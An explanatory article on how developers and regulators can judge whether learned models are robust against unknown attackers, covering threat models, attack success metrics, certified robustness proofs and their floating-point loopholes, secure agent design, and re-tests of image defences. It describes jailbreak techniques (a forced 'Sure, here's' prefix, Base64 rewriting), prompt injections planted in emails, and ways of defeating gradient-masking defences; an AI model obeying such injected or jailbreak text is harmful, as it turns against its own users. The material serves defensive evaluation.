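# Accepting a learned model as robust when its future attackers are unknown

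## What it means to accept a model as robust

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Image classifiers, spam filters, malware detectors and large language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots) are learned models. In security work, a model is robust if it keeps behaving acceptably when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. The developer, customer or regulator who approves a model for use has to judge its robustness before the attackers arrive, mostly without knowing who they will be or what they will try.

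### Attacks on learned models

The usual attack on an image classifier is an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered so that the model gets it wrong. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) describes a photograph whose red, green and blue pixel values each differ from the original's by at most 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. A person can still tell what the picture shows, but a standard neural network confidently misclassifies it.

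Language models usually come with safeguards, such as refusal training or a filter, that are meant to stop them from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards. For example, a chatbot might refuse to help a user build a phishing website, but comply when the user adds "Begin your answer with 'Sure, here's'" or rewrites the request in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text.

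In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who plants text in material that the model will read. For example, an attacker might email a user an instruction to forward certain emails to the attacker's inbox, and the assistant that handles the user's email carries it out. This works because the user's instructions and the text of the message reach the model through the same channel. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, that the person harmed is often the model's own user.

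### Threat models and attack generators

Before testing a model, an evaluator has to define a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and what resources the attacker may use. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits could corrupt the model's stored parameters. The details depend on how the model will be used. For example, the buyer of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

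For images, researchers commonly allow the attacker to replace an image x only with an image x′ within some small distance ε of it, for instance by changing no pixel by more than ε. Carlini and colleagues concede that this limit matches real threats poorly, but they defend it because it is precise and because a model that fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under a more realistic one.

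Language models have no comparable limit. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that researchers almost always let the attacker type anything, and that "harmful" output has no formal definition. If every prompt that produced harmful text counted as a successful attack, then so would asking the model to repeat a harmful passage the attacker had just typed. A usable threat model for a chatbot therefore has to specify which requests count, what access the attacker has, how many attempts are allowed, and who judges the answers.

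An attack generator is any algorithm, AI system or team of people that produces attacks for a test. Against an image classifier, it is often an algorithm that calculates which small pixel changes most increase the model's error, makes them, and repeats. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent generator for language models called Shade, an automated agent trained on a range of attack strategies. Beam's developers commissioned the security company Gray Swan to test the model with Shade. Shade makes up to 200 attempts per scenario, and either a language model with a scoring rubric or a fixed check of the system's final state determines whether each attempt succeeded.

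Some generators produce static attacks, which are prepared in advance and do not change in response to the system. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted against a particular defence. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues that a study testing only a fixed alteration against a fixed defence cannot support a claim about attackers who know the defence or can keep trying.

### Measures and criteria

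Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack within the threat model. Strictly, this means under every attack that the threat model permits. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) uses such a definition, in which an image counts only if the model labels it correctly both unaltered and under every alteration smaller than a given radius. No laboratory can try every alteration, so attack testing measures accuracy only under the particular attacks tried.

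Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attacker goals, on which an attack achieves its aim. This choice matters a great deal. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The method that scored 89% drew 392 responses to each harmful request and submitted the most promising one for judgement, while the other drew only one response. If each response has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta. They sent each request 50 times at a setting that makes responses more random, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests.

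An acceptance criterion is a rule, fixed before testing, for which evidence is enough to approve a model for a given use. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, requires developers of the most advanced models to write down how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must also include a safety margin for, among other things, tests that fail to reveal what a model can do and safeguards that someone circumvents. The chapter requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" but sets no numerical threshold, so developers choose the level themselves. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that they choose in advance, so that they cannot loosen their tolerance when a release is near.

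A criterion also has to specify the model version. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that robustness to matched attacks improved markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but that the point release Fable 5.1 lost most of the gain. An operator who relied on Fable 5's results for Fable 5.1 would have approved an untested model.

### One successful attack, many failed ones

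A single successful attack refutes the claim that a model withstands every attack in the threat model, but a failed attack shows only that one generator, with its particular settings and budget, found nothing. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, describes the same asymmetry in computer security. Observation can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. Herley's example is a password of six lowercase letters that had protected an account at a large online retailer for fifteen years. This doesn't prove the password safe, because the bad outcome may not have happened yet.

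Herley adds that if nobody can observe security, nobody can refute the claim that a particular precaution is *necessary* for it either. A list of acceptance criteria will therefore tend to grow, because new attacks can always justify adding a requirement and no observation can show that an existing one is unnecessary. For the same reason, a failed item doesn't prove that the model would come to harm in use.

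Failed attacks are also weak evidence of robustness because attacks are easy to get wrong. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports training six defences for agents that learn by trial and error, then running 432 differently tuned versions of one attack against them. Settings that worked against one defence often failed against others, so a tester who borrowed settings from an earlier study could easily have mistaken the failure of a badly tuned attack for robustness.

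Mathematically the asymmetry becomes a pair of bounds. Write S(x) for the set of inputs that the threat model lets an attacker substitute for x. The model is robustly correct on x if it gives the right label for every member of S(x), and the true robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which this holds. Any particular attack picks one member of S(x), or a few. A model that is right on all of them is right on those few, so accuracy under the attack can never be lower than the true figure. Certified robustness works from the other side. It is a proof that no attack in a precisely defined set can change the model's output on a given input. Every input that the model labels correctly and that such a proof covers is robustly correct, but there may be others that the method was unable to prove. Hence:

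certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any tested attack

Suppose a tester has 1,000 images. A weak attack leaves the model correct on 700 of them, or 70%, and a stronger attack leaves it correct on 520, or 52%. A proof shows that the model withstands every permitted attack on 350, or 35%. The true robust accuracy on these images therefore lies between 35% and 52%, with the stronger attack's result replacing the 70% as the upper bound. The model fails on 480 images. The remaining 170 are undecided because no attack has broken them and no proof covers them. A better attack would lower the upper bound, and a better proof would raise the lower one.

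The tester can sometimes lower the upper bound without a new attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as a failure if any attack breaks it, instead of computing a separate average for each attack. If the weak attack broke 20 images that the stronger one missed, the model would have failed on 500 images in all, and the bound would drop from 52% to 50%.

Whether the interval is narrow enough to decide acceptance depends on the criterion. If the criterion requires a robust accuracy of at least 30% on the test set, the model passes, because the proof guarantees that much. If it requires 60%, the model fails, because the stronger attack reduces its accuracy below that level. A threshold of 40% falls inside the interval, so the criterion must also specify whether the undecided images count for or against the model.

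The bounds hold only if the proof and the attacks use the same threat model. If they do, each can be used to check the other. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports that, under a standard suite of automated attacks, its certified models' accuracy stayed above the certified figure at every attack budget. Accuracy below that figure would have revealed a mistake somewhere. The interval between the bounds also describes only the images in the test set, and extending it to future images requires a further statistical step.

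Rando and colleagues find that no existing defence for language models provides a level of security that can be formally analysed, so the lower bound for chatbots, the guaranteed share, is zero, and their robustness can be assessed only by attacking them. The results of those attacks are also less reliable than they are for images, because they depend on a judgement of whether an answer was harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and an automated judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. Because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems, the measured success rates are 60% and 46%.

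### Why ordinary reliability testing does not settle the matter

Engineers often establish reliability by running a system on many typical inputs and counting failures. If a model fails on one input in a million, a tester who draws 10,000 inputs at random has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs one time in a billion. Such rare failures may not matter much to ordinary users. For many products, an average of one failure per million random requests is a good record.

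A model that fails on one in a million inputs from ordinary users is close to certain to fail for an attacker who wants it to, because the attacker can search for a failing input. Someone who can compute how the model's error responds to each change in the input may find one in a few hundred steps. Even a machine guessing blindly has a 63% chance of finding one within a million tries. The attacker can then reuse that input until somebody repairs the model. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, there are prompts that will trigger it. The theorem does not establish how hard those prompts are to find, but testing can address that question.

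Carlini and colleagues argue that if a capable attacker searches hard for a failure and finds none, this is strong evidence against accidental failures too.

### Three senses of "unknown attacker"

People who worry about unknown attackers may be worried about different things, and evidence that addresses one worry can be useless for another.

An attacker may make only the changes that the threat model permits, but find them by a method the testers did not think of. Many early defences for image classifiers failed against such methods. These defences distorted the signal that standard attack algorithms follow when they search for a damaging change, so those attacks did not work. The damaging changes still existed, and other researchers found them by querying the model from outside or by following a different signal. A valid proof fully covers this case because it applies to every permitted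 change, however an attacker finds it. Attack testing helps only to the extent that its attack generator finds the changes that later attackers would find.

Sometimes the evaluator knows what access the attacker will have but can only guess at **the attacker's time, money and skill**. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 18% in 20 attempts and 87% in 200. Real attempts are not independent, and a skilled attacker learns from each one. Vassilev and colleagues warn that present evaluations may miss weaknesses open to "actors with more time, resourcing, or luck". Guesses about skill also go out of date. In the study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, an attacker model found the failures without a human expert, in a campaign that lasted days.

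In an **attack outside the threat model**, the attacker does something that the threat model excluded or never mentioned. A classifier hardened against tiny changes to every pixel may still fail when someone puts on patterned eyeglasses or sticks a label on an object. OpenAI found that hardening a model against one type of distortion can even reduce its robustness to another. Security proofs for ciphers also cover only the attacks they model. In 1999, when NIST was choosing a new encryption standard, its *Status Report on the First Round* discussed DFC, a candidate whose designers had proved it secure against some forms of attack under a certain mathematical model. Other cryptographers then applied attacks outside that model to weakened versions of the cipher, and the designers conceded that provable security "is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability".

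Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack from outside the stated threat model does not break a defence, because the designers never promised to stop it. That rule is fair for researchers comparing defences, but less useful to whoever approved the model. That person has to deal with the harm whether or not the threat model covered the attack, and needs separate grounds for thinking that the threat model resembles the attackers the model will meet.

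### Kerckhoffs's principle

It is a standard principle in cryptography that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated it in 1883. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to learned models, arguing that the threat model should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. One reason is that an attacker with full knowledge can do everything an ignorant one can, so a model that withstands informed attackers also withstands uninformed ones, but the reverse does not follow.

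The principle allows some secrets. Carlini and colleagues say a secret should be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible to work out by querying the system. Random numbers qualify if the defence draws new ones for each input. A fixed random value added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A model's parameters also make a poor secret by these tests. Replacing them means retraining the model, and Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have already recovered part of the internal structure of commercial language models by sending them specially crafted queries.

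Secrecy can still slow attackers down, and Vassilev and colleagues list limits on published information and on the number of queries among the measures that may make attacks harder. Secrecy becomes a problem when an approval depends on it. If the testers knew nothing about a model's filter, their failure to get past it shows at most how the filter performs while its design stays secret, and the developer may have no quick replacement once attackers learn the design. An acceptance criterion that follows Kerckhoffs would require that testers receive the design before they start.

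## Mathematical proofs of robustness and their assumptions

A proof of robustness is a statement about every input in a defined set. For a classifier f and an image x, it usually takes this form:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x

The statement covers every such x′, so it holds no matter how an attacker finds the image, even with a search method invented after the approval.

Researchers measure distance in several ways, called norms, so a radius means little unless its norm is stated. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes.

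There are too many permitted images to check one by one. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If an attacker may change each value by up to 2 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, there are about 5³⁰⁷² permitted images, a number with more than 2,000 digits. Proof methods therefore calculate with whole sets of inputs at once.

### Interval bounds on a two-neuron network

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in the network's calculation with a range that is certain to contain it. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

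h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
y = h₁ − h₂ − 0.2

The network assigns class A if y is positive and class B otherwise. The operation max(0, ·), called a ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. For the input (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 1.0, h₂ is 0.2 and y is 0.6, so the network assigns class A.

Now let an attacker change each input by up to 0.1.

1. x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.
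2. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2. It is never negative, so h₁ has the same range.
3. The difference x₁ − x₂ is smallest at 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and largest at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.4.
4. The lowest possible y is therefore 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

Since y stays positive, no permitted change can move the input to class B. This completes the proof, which took about as much arithmetic as running the network twice.

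If the attacker may change each input by 0.2, the same steps put h₁ between 0.6 and 1.4 and h₂ between 0 and 0.6. The lower bound on y becomes 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.2 = −0.2, so the proof fails, even though there is still no attack. The bound combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.4, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.8, and no single input has both.

A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. Interval bound propagation is sound but incomplete. The ranges it computes tend to widen from layer to layer, so on a deep network with ordinary training it often proves nothing useful. Developers who want certificates usually train the network to keep the ranges narrow, which reduces its accuracy.

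### Complete verification by branch and bound

When the bounds are inconclusive, a branch-and-bound verifier splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. In the example with changes of up to 0.2, the only uncertainty is whether x₁ − x₂ is negative, so the verifier considers one case where it is and one where it isn't.

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and y simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.2. Since x₂ is at least 0.2, y is at least 0.2.
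- If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂ − 0.2, which is at least 0.4.

Both cases are safe, so the verifier has proved what could not be proved with plain intervals. If the attacker may change each input by up to 0.35, x₂ can fall to 0.05, and the first case allows y = −0.1. The verifier then returns a counterexample, such as (0.6, 0.05), which anyone can check by running the network.

Exact verification is difficult because a network with k undecided neurons can have up to 2ᵏ cases to check. Good verifiers settle most cases in large groups, using bounds that track how each neuron depends on the input. But exact verification is NP-complete, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out, so no known method is fast on every network. In practice, a "complete" verifier also has a time limit, and some inputs remain unresolved when it runs out.

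### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's internals. Other researchers first proposed the idea with looser guarantees, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter) later proved the bound now in standard use.

The method turns an ordinary classifier f into a new classifier g. To label an image, g makes many copies, adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, labels them all with f, and returns the most common label. If one label is much more common than the others, a small change to the original image cannot change the result, because the noisy copies of the altered image are mostly images that could equally have come from the original.

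Let p be the winning label's share of the vote. In the worst case, all the noisy images that f labels differently lie on the side towards which the attacker moves. Moving the image a distance d then lowers the share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The label keeps its majority as long as d is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

This radius is an ℓ2 distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter also proved that no larger radius follows from the vote shares alone.

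Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the certifier estimates it from a sample and uses a lower confidence bound. Suppose σ is 0.5, the certifier draws 100,000 noisy copies, all of them receive the same label, and the permitted error rate is 0.001. If the true share were p, the chance of all the copies receiving that label would be p¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The lower bound is the value of p that makes this chance 0.001, which is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. Φ⁻¹(p) is then about 3.81, and R is about 1.9. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 each.

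The sample size limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. With 1,000 copies instead of 100,000, the radius would be about 1.2. Large samples are slow to process, and in 2019 certifying one full-size photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card.

The error rate applies to each certificate, so a certifier that processes 10,000 images at a rate of 0.001 might issue as many as ten false certificates on average through unlucky noise. The deployed system, however, might take a vote of only 100 copies to save time, and abstain when the result is close. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change the true majority, but may be able to make the vote so close that the system keeps abstaining. If an abstention stops a production line or locks out a user, the acceptance criterion has to address abstentions separately.

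### Certified accuracy and network size in 2025 and 2026

Recent figures come from two main sources. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the annual competition for neural-network verifiers, which includes a set of image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. It reports how many of these classifiers' labels a complete verifier could prove. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) compares several recent smoothing systems, using 10,000 noisy copies per image and an error rate of 0.001. CIFAR-10 consists of small pictures in ten classes, TinyImageNet of slightly larger ones in 200 classes, and ImageNet of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes.

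| Dataset | Norm and radius | Accuracy at radius 0 | Certified accuracy | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | complete verifier | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | complete verifier | Ladner and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | complete verifier | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 86.6% | 57.0% | smoothing, σ = 0.25 | Sun and colleagues |
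| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | smoothing, σ = 0.5 | Sun and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | 74.4% | 52.4% | smoothing, σ = 0.5 | Sun and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 2.0 | 56.0% | 24.0% | smoothing, σ = 1.0 | Sun and colleagues |

The ImageNet figures have risen since 2019, when the best smoothed classifiers reached 49%, 37% and 19% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. Much of the gain comes from placing a denoiser, an image model that removes the added noise, in front of the classifier. The noise level still limits the radius a system can certify. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 noisy copies, the largest certifiable radius is about 1.6, so the system that certifies 52.4% of images at radius 1.0 certifies none at 2.0. Sun and colleagues use a second smoothed model to choose the noise level for each image, and their system certifies 60.6%, 48.0% and 17.0% of ImageNet images at the same three radii.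 At each radius, one of the fixed-noise systems does better, but none of them does well at all three.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a much higher figure, 81.0% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0, where the previous best in its comparison was 29.2%. However, an ℓ1 radius covers fewer images than an ℓ2 radius of the same size. The method also calculates the effect of the noise on a locally linear approximation of the network, so a buyer would need a proven limit on the approximation's error to use the result as a guarantee.

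*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 main benchmarks. The competition grew to 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

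The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters. The winner proved all 18 of the properties set for it, but some of them let the attacker change only one pixel. The competition's small vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, have only about 70,000 parameters. The winner proved 123 of the 200 properties set for these, each allowing ℓ∞ changes of 1/255 to a CIFAR-10 image. The organisers of that benchmark had already removed the images that were easy to prove or easy to attack, so the 61.5% proved is not the networks' certified accuracy. The comparison shows that parameter count alone is a poor predictor of whether a network can be verified, since the architecture and the size of the permitted change matter as much.

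The verifier's time limit can affect which model looks more robust. At a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the network in the table has a certified accuracy of 66.0%, and the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds on another 6.6% of images. A wider version has a certified accuracy of 60.3%, but the verifier timed out on another 14.3% of images. The true robust accuracy may be anywhere from 66.0% to 72.6% for the narrower network and from 60.3% to 74.6% for the wider one, so either could be more robust.

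### Errors in arithmetic and software

Most proofs assume that the network calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 if evaluated from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction is done first. Graphics cards may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function used in some networks, which never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

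Szász and colleagues exploited this gap by building networks that detect features of the computer they run on, such as the order or precision of its additions, and change their classifications when they find a particular combination. The misbehaviour does not occur in exact arithmetic, so every verifier they tested approved the networks.

A robustness proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold when the network runs in floating point, and how much this matters depends on who supplied the model. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined a certifier that calculates a constant L for each network. Moving the input a distance ε can reduce the top class's lead over any rival by at most Lε, so the certifier certifies the input if the lead is larger than that. The certifier's code had been formally verified, but the proof assumed that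 the network used exact arithmetic. Murray searched three honestly trained networks for pairs of inputs that refuted the certificates, and found them only at ℓ2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter. Murray found none between ordinary test images and their neighbours at the standard radii.

Murray then took the role of a dishonest supplier, adding a huge constant inside a digit classifier and subtracting its effect again at the end. In exact arithmetic the two nearly cancel, but in 32-bit arithmetic they leave large rounding errors. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images as robust at radius 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false. On similarly altered classifiers, at least 2.5% of the certificates were false for clothing images and at least 7.9% for CIFAR-10 images.

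The remedy is to include rounding in the proof, as Murray's own certifier does by bounding how much rounding can change the network's outputs. It rejects every certificate that the search refuted. It takes milliseconds per image and loses few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recover most of those lost. Murray had a computer check the theory behind the certifier, but the program that applies the theory is unverified Python, so a bug could still produce a false certificate.

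Verifiers are also complicated programs, and some have bugs. In VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and Vibecheck gave none. One unfinished tool gave 955, which its author attributes partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer properties, compared with 123 for the overall winner. ACT may be better at transformers, but the benchmark results can't be used to confirm this because the designers had removed most of the images with known counterexamples. Another entrant, SobolBox, works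 by sampling and received full marks on two benchmarks, although its developer describes its positive verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

It would help if verifiers produced a written proof for a separate, simpler program to check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal. Until that is normal, a cautious buyer could check that two independently written verifiers agree, and ask for the exact number format and hardware that the certificate assumes.

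### When the permitted set does not match the attacker

A correct proof of robustness can still leave out the changes a model will face in use. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, verifiers try to prove that a robot's vision system recognises an object when the camera moves by about 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. A working robot's camera moves much further than that, and an attacker could put something in front of it. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 properties, but this is almost no evidence that the system would cope with larger movements or a blocked view.

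Another benchmark uses a second neural network to generate images of slanted handwritten digits, intended to represent a more realistic change. The proof covers every image that the generator can produce within certain settings. It does not establish that real slanted handwriting looks like the generator's output, which has to be measured separately.

A proof's assumptions can match real conditions much more closely when a network has only a few inputs, each with a clear physical meaning. The ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft on turning to avoid a collision, and their five inputs describe the positions and motion of two aircraft. Verifiers can check a rule over a whole region of flight situations instead of a tiny neighbourhood around one example. Three tools settled all 186 of the ACAS Xu problems in 2026, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. Nobody has a similarly short description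 of everything an attacker might do to an image or a sentence.

### Certified defences for language models

For text, the robustness property is hard even to state formally. Harm has no formal definition, and a proof that covered paraphrases of a request would also need a formal definition of meaning.

One way round this is to convert sentences into lists of numbers and define the permitted set as a range of those numbers. VNN-COMP's safeNLP benchmark does this for two small classifiers, one that recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a machine and one that concerns medical questions. For each sentence, the designers generated variants with altered characters, altered words or new phrasing, used a language model to turn each variant into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier then had to determine whether the classifier gives the right answer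 everywhere in the box. The best tools settled all 1,080 problems, and the classifier was right throughout the box in 418 of them.

This guarantee covers a classifier with 128 hidden neurons but not the much larger model that turns sentences into numbers. A paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box, where the guarantee doesn't apply. Conversely, a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence a person could type.

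Erase-and-check, a method from 2023, defends against attacks that append a string of odd-looking tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) to a harmful request. The system runs a harmfulness filter on the whole prompt, then again with the last token removed, then the last two, and so on up to d tokens, and refuses if the filter flags any version. If an attacker appended at most d tokens to a request that the filter flags as harmful, one of the versions checked is the original request, so the system is certain to refuse. The proof doesn't depend on how the filter works internally.

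Erase-and-check's guarantee requires the filter to recognise the plain request. It does not cover an attacker who rewrites the request in Base64, paraphrases it or appends more than d tokens. Every extra check also makes the filter more likely to reject an innocent prompt. The guaranteed share is therefore above zero for a narrow threat model but still zero for the usual one, in which the attacker may type anything.

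### Agents that are secure by design

An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email. Its designer can prove properties of the surrounding software without proving anything about the model itself. CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, applies this idea to prompt injection.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email the minutes of yesterday's meeting to a colleague. In CaMeL, one language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to find the minutes, look up the colleague's address, and send the message. A second model reads the documents and extracts the address, but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before each action. If the minutes contain a planted instruction to delete the user's files, the system does not delete them,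 because text in a document cannot add a step to the program, even if it fully controls the second model's output.

The planted text can still corrupt the data. It might persuade the second model that the attacker's address is the colleague's, and then only the rules can prevent the leak, such as a rule that confidential files may go only to addresses in the user's contacts. Somebody has to write those rules, and a user who tires of approving exceptions may approve a harmful one. The guarantee also doesn't cover false content. An attacker who plants a lie in a document can make the assistant's summary wrong without triggering any forbidden action. The design doesn't suit requests such as "do whatever this email asks", where the steps have to come from the untrusted text. All these protections also depend on the program that runs the steps being free of serious bugs.

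### The value of a narrow proof

Despite these exclusions, proofs are worth having, mainly because they end the cycle of new defences and stronger attacks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter recount that researchers first turned to proofs for this reason. An attacker who stays inside the proven set gains nothing from a better algorithm or a larger budget, so testers can spend their time on attacks outside it.

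The value of a robustness proof depends on how hard it is for an attacker to use inputs outside the set it covers. Someone who must get an altered image past a human inspector may be limited to small changes, in which case a proof covering small changes removes much of the danger. A proof that rules out attacks using appended text does little to stop a jailbreaker who can easily paraphrase instead.

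The protection a certificate gives also depends on whether the attacker can choose the input. A certified accuracy of 66% is an average over test images, and an attacker who can choose will pick from the other 34%. To defend against this, the system can run the certifier on each input as it arrives and send uncertified inputs to a person. Suppose an attacker changes x into x′, staying within ε, and the system certifies x′ at radius ε. Then x is also within ε of x′, so the model gives both the same label and the attack has failed. Certifiers like Murray's are fast enough for this, but on a model with 66% certified accuracy, up to a third of ordinary inputs might also need human review.

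## Laboratory tests of image classifiers and Go programs with stronger or unseen attacks

Most defences have no proof of robustness, so their published robustness figures come from attacks that the designers chose and ran. Researchers have tested these figures against other attackers in two ways. In a re-test, an outside team attacks a published defence more skilfully while keeping to the threat model its designers stated. In a held-out test, the experimenters withhold some types of attack from the defender until the model is finished.

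### Gradient masking

Researchers usually attack image classifiers with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly makes the small pixel changes that most increase the model's error. It finds these changes from the gradient, which measures how fast the error grows as each pixel value changes. If a step takes the image outside the permitted distance from the original, PGD brings it back inside.

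A defence masks its gradients if it makes this list useless to the attacker without removing the images that fool the model. Suppose a classifier changes its answer when a certain pixel value rises above 0.65, and a defence first rounds every value to the nearest tenth. If the pixel starts at 0.64, a tiny change leaves the rounded value at 0.6, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But raising the pixel to 0.66 still changes the answer, because it rounds to 0.7.

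Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, developed three ways round the problem.

- If the defence contains a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, the attacker runs the image through the whole defence as usual, but substitutes a smooth approximation of that step when calculating the gradient. For rounding, it is often enough to pretend that the step does nothing.
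- If the defence makes random changes to the image or the network, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- If the defence passes the image through a long loop of calculations, the gradient may shrink to nothing or become enormous. The attacker then rewrites the problem to search only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

### The re-tests of 2018 and 2020

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner applied these techniques to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been claimed, but not proven, to be robust against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven masked their gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially.

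One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, which attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to label the attacked images correctly. They reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30%, below the 47% they measured for adversarial training alone. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the model never learned to resist a strong one.

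In the designers' own tests, images made to fool a different network reduced the model's accuracy to 67%, while their attack with full access to the model reduced it only to 80%. The attack with more access should have done at least as well. Athalye and colleagues list this as one of five warning signs that a defence masks its gradients. However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that checking for all five cannot establish whether it does.

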